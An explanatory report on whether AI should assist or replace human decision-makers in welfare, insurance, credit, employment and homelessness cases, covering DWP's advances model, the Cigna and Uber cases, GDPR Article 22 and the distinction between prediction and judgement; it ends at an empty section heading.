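# Whether AI should assist or replace human judgement in decisions about rights and reputations

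## How AI enters decisions about people

Governments and companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a benefit, a job, a loan, bail or medical cover, and whom to accuse of fraud or cheating. Most of these decisions affect rights, meaning that they change a named person's legal position, income or liberty, or their access to work, care or services. An accusation can also damage someone's reputation. Many laws and institutions hold that AI should assist the people who make such decisions, not replace them. AI assists when it supplies information, a score or a draft, and a person who could decide otherwise makes the decision. It replaces that person when its output settles the outcome, even if an official signs the decision afterwards.

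An administrative decision now passes through several people and programs, so finding the step that settles the outcome takes some work. British welfare is an unusually well-documented example.

### One claim, from data to letter

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays pensions and benefits to around 23 million people in Great Britain, according to *DWP's approach to innovation*, an October 2026 report by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog. People who claim Universal Credit, its main working-age benefit, wait some weeks for their first payment. Those who cannot wait can ask for an advance, a loan of up to the estimated first payment. DWP used to verify applicants' circumstances face to face before paying an advance. It now runs the requests through a statistical model, which it describes in a public transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*.

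Suppose a cleaner loses her job, claims Universal Credit and asks for an advance. She enters her circumstances online, and DWP's computers check some of them against other departments' records, such as her income with the tax authority and her immigration status with the Home Office. According to the magazine Big Issue, Amnesty International noted that checks like these often have "very little, if any, human oversight". If the tax record still shows wages from her old job, the system may calculate her payment from the wrong income before any official has looked at her case.

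The Universal Credit system then passes her claim data to the model, which returns a probability that the request is fraudulent. This is a risk score, a number estimating how likely a person is to do something or have something happen to them, and it has not yet affected her. DWP trained the model on the outcomes of past requests, so the score reflects how closely hers resembles those recorded as fraudulent.

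The outcome then depends on the threshold, the score at which the system starts to treat a request as high risk. People set it before she applied, without knowing anything about her. If her score falls below it and no other fraud control picks her out, the money normally arrives the same day. Software has then settled the outcome in her favour, and DWP describes such requests as "approved automatically".

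If her score is above the threshold, the request goes to a reviewer, a DWP employee who checks the AI output before it takes effect. The reviewer looks at the available information and approves or declines the request, without seeing the score or knowing that the model sent the case. According to DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP also mixes in a random sample of low-risk requests, so the reviewer can infer little from being sent a case. These precautions work against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence or to stop looking for such evidence. Here a person may decide the outcome, and DWP states that a person always does. Claimants whom the model flags and the reviewer approves typically wait one day longer for their money.

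Finally, the cleaner receives a letter or a message in her online account. If the reviewer has declined her request, the cleaner can ask again or appeal in the ordinary way, and her underlying claim for Universal Credit continues. A real drawback of hiding the score is that the reviewer cannot tell her a model picked out her request, because the reviewer does not know.

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. In the cleaner's case, the probability is a prediction and the high-risk flag works as a recommendation to look closer. The employee's refusal is the decision, and withholding the money executes it. DWP writes in its transparency record that "All payment decisions are made by a human", but elsewhere in the record it compares flagged requests with the ones that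 go through automatically. Both statements can be true only if an automatic approval does not count as a decision. Few claimants will object to automatic approval, so the promise is probably best read as applying to refusals.

### Rules, scores and text

Three kinds of system are in use: fixed rules in software, statistical models such as the advances model, and language models. Each kind fails differently.

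Fixed rules apply conditions that a person wrote down, such as refusing a claim if savings exceed the legal limit. Anyone who can read the code can trace an outcome back to the rule, and the usual faults are bad data or a rule that misstates the law. Many people would not call this AI, but it probably accounts for most of the automation in welfare. The technology news site DIGIT reported a minister's figure of 58 automated technologies at DWP, which had processed nearly 50 million benefit claims. Little of that can have been machine learning, because in July 2025 a minister told Parliament that the advances model was the department's only machine learning model in live service at scale (Parallel Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2025).

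In 2020, South Africa introduced a digital programme to identify who qualified for its Social Relief of Distress grant. The High Court later found the automated vetting system unconstitutional and invalid. The government appealed, and in August 2026 the case was still waiting for the Supreme Court of Appeal, as the legal scholar Mark Gaffley explained in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

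Statistical models find patterns in past cases and apply them to new ones. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* describes a smaller tool that works in about the simplest way possible. It searches each claimant's message for certain words and phrases, multiplies what it finds by weights, and calculates the probability that the message is urgent. It flags the message if that probability is above a chosen threshold. Larger models work similarly but use more inputs, and people may not be able to interpret their weights.

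DWP withholds the number of advance requests it scores, but *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, puts it at almost a million a year. The department is also extending the method. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the department was testing an AI model that identifies Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. A month earlier, according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the government had told Parliament that DWP does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The two statements are compatible only because a review is less than a fraud investigation.

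In the United States, roughly 36 million people receive food assistance through the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP). Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in AI that analyses SNAP cases and flags potential problems. The states have a financial motive, because under a new federal law most states whose payment error rate reaches 6 per cent will eventually have to pay part of the cost of benefits. The national rate was 10.62 per cent in the 2025 fiscal year. That rate includes underpayments, and most of the errors are honest mistakes.

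Language models can summarise a case file, draft a letter or recommend an outcome. An official who reads a summary instead of the file bases the decision on what the summary contains, and may never see anything that looks like a score. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, distinguishes generative AI, which includes language models, from systems that perform one specific task. It also describes AI agents, software that can make decisions and act, alone or together, towards objectives people have specified in advance. An agent with enough access could in principle handle a case from reading the file to writing the letter without human involvement.

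There is less evidence of language models being used in benefit decisions. The National Audit Office's examples from DWP include AI that helps keep child maintenance payments flowing and AI that helps produce staff training materials. The second use is drafting and doesn't decide anyone's entitlement.

Good counts across all three kinds are hard to find. The UK government keeps a public register of algorithmic tools. Trendall (2026) found 125 entries in it, all but nine of them from 2025 or later, in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* The increase followed a government-wide instruction to publish, so it is a better measure of disclosure than of adoption. The register covers only public bodies, and the evidence on firms describes the kinds of use more than the number of uses. Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues (2026) warn in *Personal Data as a Human Right* that scoring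 systems can act as "opaque gatekeepers" to credit, employment, housing and education. The Joint Committee on Human Rights heard of AI that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause.

### Errors and thresholds

A system that sorts people can wrongly flag someone, which is a false positive, or fail to flag someone it should have, which is a false negative. The number of each depends on the threshold, on how well the model separates people who have the property it is meant to detect from those who don't, and on the base rate, which is the share of the population with that property. The figures below are invented and assume 10,000 requests for an advance, of which 200 are fraudulent, a base rate of 2 per cent.

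| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent requests flagged | 160 | 100 |
| Fraudulent requests missed (false negatives) | 40 | 100 |
| Honest requests flagged (false positives) | 980 | 196 |
| Honest requests not flagged | 8,820 | 9,604 |
| Share of flagged requests that are fraudulent | 14% | 34% |

Both columns use the same model. Raising the threshold spares 784 honest claimants a review and lets 60 more fraudulent requests through. Choosing between the thresholds requires judging how much a missed fraud matters compared with a delay or a wrongful refusal for someone who needs the money, and whoever sets the threshold makes that judgement for every claimant. Even at the high threshold, most flagged claimants are honest, because honest claimants far outnumber fraudulent ones.

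Such a table is difficult to fill in for real systems. DWP counts a referral as correct when the reviewer refuses the advance, so a wrongful refusal counts as a success for the model. To find false negatives, it relies on the random sample of low-risk requests that it sends to reviewers. The base rate is missing because DWP has no programme of random checks to measure the exact share of requests that are fraudulent, as its most senior official acknowledged in a letter to MPs (Schofield, 2025, in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) puts overpayments from fraud at 6.8 per cent of Universal Credit spending in 2025-26, but that figure does not show what share of claimants committed fraud.

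The gap matters for judging DWP's claim that the model is 2.9 times more effective at identifying fraudulent advances than a random sample. If the sample mirrors the general run of requests, and 1 request in 100 is fraudulent, then about 3 in every 100 flagged requests are fraudulent. If 10 in 100 are fraudulent, the figure is 29. Being flagged is therefore a very different experience for claimants in the two cases, even though the multiplier is the same. DWP does know how many refusals followed a flag. Schofield wrote that there were about 7,000 in three years, which Trendall works out at 2,300 a year, less than 0.2 per cent of the number of advances DWP paid in 2024-25.

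### What a fair procedure requires

A correct decision can still be unfair because of how an authority reached it. Procedural fairness concerns this process, and lawyers usually find four things in it. The person should have notice, which means learning that a decision is coming, and what the case against them is, in time to respond. They should have a hearing, which may be entirely in writing, as long as someone considers what they say. They should get reasons good enough to let them accept the outcome or challenge it. The decision-maker should be unbiased, with no stake in the result and a mind open to persuasion. How much of each the law requires varies with the country and with what the person stands to lose.

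All four requirements apply to the cleaner's request. DWP's privacy policy mentions AI as one way it may process claimants' data, which gives her some notice but doesn't tell her that a model flagged her. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them. If an automatic check acts on a faulty tax record, she has no hearing in which to explain the fault until afterwards. Giving reasons is particularly difficult with statistical models, because she could not answer a reason such as "your request resembles past frauds". The barristers' magazine Counsel notes that being unable to explain a decision may itself be grounds for a legal challenge where the law or fairness calls for adequate reasons. Hiding the score from the reviewer is meant to meet the fourth requirement, since an official who has just read "high risk" may have half decided already.

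### The norm and who holds it

The assist-not-replace norm is the rule that AI may inform a decision affecting rights or reputation but a human must make it. Its broadest official backing comes from UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which all 193 member states adopted, according to UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*. Under the Recommendation, "an AI system can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability". This is looser than the norm, because the same passage allows people to cede control to AI in limited contexts, as long as humans make the choice to cede it. The text is stricter about life-and-death decisions and effects that are hard to reverse, where "final human determination should apply".

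Departments that deploy AI often promise that people will be involved in decisions. A DWP spokesperson told Trendall that "real people always make the final call", while a minister answering Parliament in July 2025 spoke of "meaningful human input", according to the text on Parallel Parliament. These promises differ because a person can make the final call in a few seconds without opening the file, which the word "meaningful" presumably rules out. Data protection law makes a similar distinction. Under it, a decision is "solely automated" if an organisation takes it without meaningful human involvement, which means involvement by a person with the knowledge, time and authority to reach a different result.

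Opponents of the norm argue that a well-tested system can decide some kinds of cases more accurately, consistently and quickly than an official, and that requiring a human step in those cases adds expense, delay and the official's mistakes. They think the law should require good outcomes and a working appeal, regardless of whether a person or a machine made the first decision.

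## Where assisting ends and replacing begins

People who would accept good outcomes and a working appeal as enough still want a person involved, but later than supporters of the norm do. Much of the argument is therefore about when a person should become involved, and three versions of the norm need separate names.

- **The advice version:** a person decides every case, and the AI output is one of the things they consider. A caseworker reads the file, looks at a risk score and reaches a conclusion.
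- **The approval version:** the system proposes an outcome, and a person must sign it before it takes effect.
- **The appeal version:** the system's outcome takes effect at once, and a person looks at the case only if someone complains.

An organisation can describe any of these arrangements as human oversight, but each commits it to something different. Most people probably imagine the advice version when they hear that a human makes the decision. The approval version can involve as much human judgement as the advice version or almost none, depending on what the person does before signing. The appeal version drops the norm for the initial decision and provides human judgement only to those who ask for it. This is a different rule, though it may be a good one for some decisions.

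AI has assisted in a case if a person reached a conclusion about it before the outcome took effect, and had the knowledge, time and authority to reach a different one. Otherwise AI has replaced that person. The same system can assist people in some cases and replace them in others, as DWP's advances model does when it sends some requests to a reviewer and lets the rest go through.

### Gates and switches

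*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes two roles that the phrase "human in the loop" tends to blur. In the first, the process produces no outcome without the person's contribution. In the second, the process runs by itself, but a person outside it can stop or change the outcome. Baum and Laux call the first person a gate and the second a switch. They reserve "human in the loop" for the gate, while the switch is a "human on the loop".

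Baum and Laux argue that the human's role changes in kind when a computer no longer needs a person's approval to act and instead gives them a limited time to veto. A well-known scale of automation, published in 2000, treats this change as a single step between adjacent levels, one among many. The example of a day when all the reviewers are off sick suggests that Baum and Laux are right. Cases that need approval pile up until the reviewers return, but if the reviewers can only veto, the letters go out as usual.

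| Arrangement | If no person acts | Person's role | AI has replaced the person when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | There is no decision | Gate | They adopt the output without considering the case |
| Approval | The proposed outcome waits | Gate | They sign without the knowledge, time or authority to refuse |
| Veto window | The outcome takes effect | Switch | Nobody examines the case before the deadline |
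| Appeal | The outcome takes effect | Correction afterwards | Always, for the initial decision |

Appeals fit awkwardly into Baum and Laux's scheme. In its category for delayed correction, someone reviews the logs, perhaps weekly, and adjusts how the system treats later cases. An appeal instead reopens one person's case after the outcome has affected them. If a fault stops a driver's income, a weekly audit might fix the fault without helping that driver, while an appeal might restore the income without fixing the fault.

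The answer also depends on how broadly the process is defined. DWP's reviewer is a gate in the process of refusing advances, but in the wider process of handling requests for advances, most requests never reach a gate. The officials who chose the model's threshold have a third kind of influence, which Baum and Laux call anticipatory. They set limits beforehand and can revise them after seeing the results.

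A person who must approve every case is a gate even if they click "approve" without thinking, so having a gate guarantees very little. Baum and Laux conclude that a well-prepared switch can protect people better than an inattentive gate. That seems correct, but with a switch, the record may look the same whether the supervisor studied the case and let the outcome stand or never looked at it.

### A filter, a deadline and a signature

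Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications for a job. Software ranks them and passes the top 50 to a recruiter, who reads them carefully and hires one person. The employer can truthfully say that a human chose the new employee. AI assisted the recruiter in choosing among those 50 applicants, but it replaced the recruiter for the other 950 by rejecting them itself.

Unlike DWP's arrangement, which pays the people no official looks at, this one rejects the applicants no recruiter looks at. Giving the recruiter access to the full list would let them override the ranking, but it makes no difference to the 950 if the recruiter never scrolls down. The employer might reply that a manager chose the ranking criteria and so made the decision in advance. This is fairly persuasive for a requirement such as a valid driving licence, since the manager knew exactly who the rule would exclude. It is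 much weaker for a statistical ranking whose results the manager couldn't have predicted.

The line is harder to draw when a system acts by default. A benefits system might stop a payment at midnight on Friday unless an official cancels the stop. If an official reads the file on Thursday, considers it and lets the stop go ahead, the official has made the decision with AI assisting. If nobody opens the file, AI has replaced the official, though the claimant gets the same letter. The office could address this by requiring a signature before any payment stops, but that would cause delays when staff were busy, and officials with 300 files waiting might sign them all without reading any.

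Something like that happened at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, according to a March 2023 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna used a system called PxDx to check the tests and procedures on each claim against a list of those the company considered acceptable for the diagnosis. When they didn't match, company doctors signed the denials in batches. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors did not open patients' records. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

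Cigna disputed the account, saying that the system was simple sorting technology and not AI, that it was meant to speed up payment for routine care, and that nobody went without care because of the reviews, which took place after treatment. Matching codes against a list is a fixed rule, and if the list is sound, a doctor who studied each file might have reached the same result nearly every time. But that is an argument for letting the rule decide, and state rules called for a doctor to decide. Although a denial needed a doctor's signature, in 1.2 seconds the doctors could not have known enough about a patient to disagree, so the system had replaced them. ProPublica also reported that Cigna expected only about 5 per cent of patients to appeal, so for nearly everyone the signature would be the only human review.

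### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 therefore requires human involvement by default but, under those two exceptions, allows it to come only on appeal.

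The word "solely" is difficult because an organisation could try to escape the rule by having someone press a button at the end. Baum and Laux see this as a flaw in the wording, because a perfunctory human check seems to satisfy it. They prefer Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that people can "effectively" oversee the systems the Act classes as high-risk. They have a point about the text alone, but regulators have closed much of the gap in practice. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 discount token gestures and call for review by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

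The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company (C-634/21). SCHUFA calculates the probability that someone will repay a debt and sells this score to lenders. A lender had refused a woman a loan, and she asked SCHUFA for the data behind her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but treated the details of the calculation as a trade secret. It also maintained that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

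In this report's terms, SCHUFA claimed to assist. The Court held that calculating the score is an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score leads banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost every case. The Court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to seek an explanation from the bank, which generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores, while SCHUFA would owe her nothing under Article 22.

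The Court focused on the step that settled the outcome. A loan officer may well have had to approve the decision afterwards, but the Court's reasoning does not depend on that. It leaves much unclear, however, because the Court did not say how strong "strongly" is. If a lender refuses 98 per cent of applicants with poor scores, its staff might simply be following the score, or they might be studying each application and agreeing with a score that is usually right. To distinguish the two, one would need to know more than the refusal rate, including what the staff looked at, how long they spent and what happened when they disagreed with the score.

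### Uber's drivers

Dutch judges put roughly those questions to the taxi platform Uber. Its software checks for signs of fraud, such as a driver taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare or accepting trips without intending to complete them. Four drivers went to court in Amsterdam after Uber's systems flagged them for suspected fraud and Uber deactivated their accounts. They argued that software had made the decision without meaningful human intervention. Uber answered that its employees had investigated, and in 2021 a district court accepted this.

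The drivers appealed, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a different view in 2023. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) explains that, for three of the four drivers, the court found Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had failed to show that its reviewers had enough information or authority to change the outcome. The burden of proof mattered a great deal because the drivers could not see inside Uber's review process, and would probably have lost if they had needed to prove that the reviewers did nothing useful.

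In a related case, six drivers asked Uber for their personal data and for information about how it matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. Drivers for Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, brought a similar claim. In 2023 the Court of Appeal ordered both companies to disclose specified data and meaningful information about some of their automated systems.

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, filed a separate complaint with the French data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The Dutch authority took over the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. It had already fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million in 2024 for transferring data outside the EU, according to the CNIL's notice *Automated decisions* (2026).

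On 17 August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the second-largest fine yet under the GDPR, for incidents between 2018 and 2022. It found that Uber had broken the prohibition on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them. The CNIL describes a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber's system temporarily suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and when it permanently closed some accounts for low ratings.

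Uber rejects part of this account and calls the fine disproportionate. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber says its suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it has never automated a permanent deactivation. Uber also said few drivers were affected, citing the 126 it deactivated in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year and one reason, so it excludes the drivers Uber suspended for suspected fraud. The authority calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's turnover in 2025.

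If Uber proves that people made the permanent deactivations, the temporary suspensions would still be in question. Uber says its policies include human reviews and a chance to dispute a suspension. A review that happens after the account is suspended belongs to the appeal version, and the driver has no income from Uber in the meantime. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, gave that loss of income as the reason a computer should not make such decisions alone. Her reason seems sound even for short suspensions, although a driver locked out for an hour loses much less than one locked out for a month.

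Uber has stopped the practices and appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, an October notice from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, told Sterling that it is preparing a class action for compensation.

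### The proposal to reword Article 22

Uber's position might be stronger under a rule the EU is now negotiating. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. It would replace Article 22's right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of circumstances in which organisations may make them. It would also loosen the contract exception so that it applies even when a human could have made the decision.

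The second change matters more in practice. At present, a company's claim that it needed to automate can be weakened if a human could do the job equally well. Turki reports on a study for the European Trade Union Institute in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the Commission's wording to the case of the four drivers. They concluded that Uber could argue that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers even though staff could have done the work. Uber would still have to show that the automation was "necessary", and drivers would keep the right to human intervention afterwards. For contracts, the law would therefore move some way from requiring a human to make the decision towards requiring a human to review it on appeal.

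The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, have resisted part of the plan. By March 2026 a first Council draft appeared to have dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an analysis by a network of digital rights groups. The Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the explanatory note to a second draft in April, describes a compromise that keeps the prohibition and the individual's right. However, the looser reading of "necessary" survived in a recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that courts use to interpret an EU law. Recital 38 of the May draft, the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), makes the same concession and adds that an organisation choosing between equally effective automated methods should use the less intrusive one. A company accused of automating unnecessarily could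 cite such a recital in court, so keeping the article's structure would not fully preserve the present protection.

The Council of the EU agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as it announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks with the Parliament and the Commission can begin once the Parliament has its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that this should happen in February, and that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Members of the Parliament must first deal with more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and online privacy, according to the privacy group noyb's *Ranking*. Until the institutions agree, the existing Article 22 applies.

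### Meaningful involvement in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten this part of it. Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, in force since February 2026, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Like SCHUFA, a ruling that British courts may take into account but need not follow, this suggests that a decision is harder to attribute to a person the more it depends on a score.

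British law now attaches different consequences to the answer. Organisations may generally make significant decisions by automated means alone, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records, but they must provide safeguards after the decision under Article 22C. So the UK has largely adopted the appeal version, and the definition of meaningful involvement mainly determines who gets those safeguards. This gives employers an incentive to have a recruiter sign off on software's rejections, because they may then not have to offer applicants a way to contest them. Applicants have no easy way of finding out how long the recruiter spent. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, so the boundary could shift without a new Act of Parliament.

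The Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed a more demanding standard in September 2026. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, quotes its view that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough. The reviewer should be informed and independent enough to form an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, chief scientific adviser at a UK government department but writing in a personal capacity, adds from engineering that the reviewer must also have permission to act on that view and the practical power to do so in the time available. The Committee's standard is a recommendation to the government and not yet law, but it works well as a test of the cases above. Cigna's doctors would fail it because they did not open the records and so were not well enough informed. Uber could not show that its reviewers had either the information or the authority.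 Crick's addition matters for the official with 300 files on a Friday, who may be well informed and independent but still have no time to disagree.

Giving reviewers more information can make them less independent. DWP hides the risk score from its reviewers, which protects their independence, but they then can't examine why the model flagged a claimant and may miss an error in the data behind the score. If they saw the score, they could question it, but it might also influence how they see the claimant. Baum and Laux suggest testing for this influence by asking whether the person could have formed the same judgement by independent means. They think a judge who weighs a reoffending score alongside the facts of the case normally could. In their view, a clinician could not if long work with an early-warning system has changed their sense of which patients are in danger, because the clinician's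 judgement now depends partly on what they have absorbed from the system. Such a person could be experienced, conscientious and free to override the system, and still be a poor check on it.

One remedy is to have reviewers record their own view before they see the output, so that any disagreement is visible. Another is to have someone outside the front line look for patterns across many decisions. Baum and Laux recommend this where the same person must both run a process and oversee it. Both remedies take time, and how much either helps depends on how reviewers behave when they disagree with a machine, which researchers have tested in experiments.

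## The difference between a prediction and a judgement

A reviewer can disagree with a machine about what is likely to happen, which is a prediction, or about what should be done as a result, which is a judgement. Supporters of the norm often say that machines can predict but only people can judge.

Judgement here means applying a standard to a particular case. A standard states a requirement in general terms, such as that a person must be "vulnerable" or must have behaved "reasonably". A rule is more specific, such as a savings limit. An official needs only a bank balance to apply the limit, but to decide whether someone is vulnerable, the official must work out what the word means and whether it applies to that person.

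### The parts of a decision

English councils generally have to house homeless people who are vulnerable because of an illness or disability, among other groups. Suppose a man with epilepsy loses his flat and applies to his council. The housing officer's decision has five parts.

| Part | The officer's question | What AI systems do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding facts | How often does he have seizures, and does anyone help him? | Fixed rules check records. Language models pick facts out of letters and reports. |
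| Predicting | What would probably happen to him without a home? | Statistical models specialise in this. Language models can also estimate it. |
| Interpreting the standard | How much worse off than other people must he be to count as vulnerable? | Language models can propose a reading. The other systems use one that people built in. |
| Weighing | Do his seizures matter more than his sister's support? | Statistical models apply weights fitted to past cases. Language models can argue for a balance. |
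| Choosing whether to make an exception | He missed the deadline for medical evidence because he was in hospital. Should it still count? | Fixed rules allow only the exceptions someone wrote down. Language models can argue for a new one. |

Whoever writes a fixed rule does the interpreting and weighing beforehand. A statistical model weighs facts itself, but it uses whatever weights best reproduced past outcomes. It might count a missed appointment twice as much as a hospital stay even if nobody thought it should.

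A system that performs one part of a decision can affect the other parts. Daly's *Algorithms, Administrative Law and Administrative Justice* quotes a description of a British tool that rated visa applications red, amber or green. Caseworkers had to spend more time on a red application and justify approving it to a more senior colleague. The tool only sorted applications, but it made approving a red one harder than refusing it, so it probably also influenced how caseworkers weighed them.

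### What a model learns from old records

A statistical model learns to predict a target, which is something recorded in its training data. The target problem arises when this target differs from what matters legally. A court setting bail may want to know whether a defendant will commit a crime, but a model trained on arrests predicts arrests, which also depend on where the police patrol and whom they stop.

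The Oxford computer scientist Reuben Binns gives an example from lending in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019). If bank clerks have been more lenient with men about repayment deadlines, the records will show men as better borrowers, and a model trained on them will treat the clerks' leniency as the men's reliability. Testing the model on more of the same records won't reveal the fault.

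Huq (2026) applies the problem to homelessness in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, where he argues that officials must inquire into the tools they rely on. In his example, a tool learns what housing officers decided about earlier applicants, but the statute concerns how vulnerable the new applicant would be.

In *Hotak v Southwark* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that the applicant must be "significantly more vulnerable than ordinarily vulnerable as a result of being homeless". *Clarke v RB of Greenwich* (2026) quotes this test and a later explanation, under which the officer compares the applicant with an ordinary person who has become homeless. The applicant must face a harm, or a risk of one, that the ordinary person would not, and it must noticeably affect how well he can deal with homelessness. Cornerstone Barristers' *10 years on Nzolameso and Hotak* (2025) explains that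 the officer must also pay close attention to the applicant's particular circumstances and consider them together.

Suppose the tool gives the man with epilepsy a score of 0.3, meaning that officers found about 30 per cent of applicants with similar records vulnerable. Even if the score describes the officers' decisions accurately, he might still easily meet the test. The officers may have been wrong about many of the other 70 per cent, or his seizures may be worse than those of the other applicants.

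Lawyers for homeless people have suspected officers of that kind of error. An article in New Law Journal complained that councils, even after *Hotak*, clearly believed they could keep using their old arguments to avoid findings of vulnerability. Decisions from before 2015 have another defect, because officers then compared applicants with people who were already homeless, which was usually a harder test to pass. A tool trained on either set of decisions would repeat the councils' legal mistakes and score well for accuracy by doing so.

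Training the tool on what later happened to applicants would only partly help, because the council never sees how the people it housed would have coped on the street, and it may lose touch with those it turned away. Even if the tool could forecast seizures and injuries perfectly, someone would still have to decide whether the difference was significant.

New officers also learn from their colleagues' past decisions, but an officer who reads *Hotak* can see that the old comparison was wrong and stop using it the same day, while the tool will keep using it until someone corrects the training data. This difference supports the position in Local Government Lawyer's *How AI could rewrite homelessness law* that AI may assist with homelessness reviews but qualified officers must keep the judgement.

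### The broken leg

Even a model with the right target can miss a rare fact that makes its prediction wrong. The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in 1954, and *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) retells it. A statistical table shows that a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays, but this Friday the professor has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will put the chance near zero. The table doesn't record injuries, so its prediction stays at 90 per cent.

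Meehl accepted that experts can notice such facts, but he thought someone should count how often their exceptions are right, and ignore the experts if they do worse than the table. Some invented figures show how experts could do worse. A formula predicts a cinema visit in 1,000 cases and is right in 900. In 10 of the 100 cases it gets wrong, the person has a broken leg. An expert who overrides the formula in only those 10 cases gets 910 right. If the expert also overrides it in 40 other cases on a worthless hunch, about 36 of those people will go to the cinema, and the expert's total falls to about 878.

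Recht proves a more general result. Suppose everyone with the same recorded data must receive the same predicted probability, *p*, and a share *q* of them turn out to have the outcome. A common way to score the prediction is to square the difference between *p* and what happened, counting 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it didn't. The average squared difference for the group is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. The best prediction is therefore the group's past rate, as long as the future resembles the past. Agreeing to score predictions on averages nearly guarantees that a statistical rule will win, and in most studies such rules have done at least as well as the experts. Recht objects that the person affected cares more about their own case than about the average.

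Broken-leg cases do occur in practice. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 bail cases in Harris County, Texas. For each magistrate, they generated every simple decision tree (a short sequence of yes-or-no questions) that predicted the magistrate's rulings about as well as the best one. Around 18 per cent of rulings fitted none of the trees. The researchers read the papers in 100 of these cases and traced every one to an error on a form or to information missing from the data, such as the severity of an assault. One defendant had missed court but said he had been in custody elsewhere at the time, and the magistrate released him without requiring cash bail. Since some of the 100 were only clerical errors, broken-leg cases must make up less than 18 per cent of rulings. The study also doesn't establish that the magistrates were right to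 depart from their usual pattern.

Knowing about a broken leg corrects a prediction. That is a reason to give officials more facts and the freedom to use them, but it doesn't by itself show that they need judgement. If the county added a column for custody elsewhere, a model could handle that defendant too. Other exceptions remain even when every prediction is correct. If a family earns one dollar more than the limit for a benefit, the official can know everything about the family and still have to choose whether the limit should apply.

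### Individual justice

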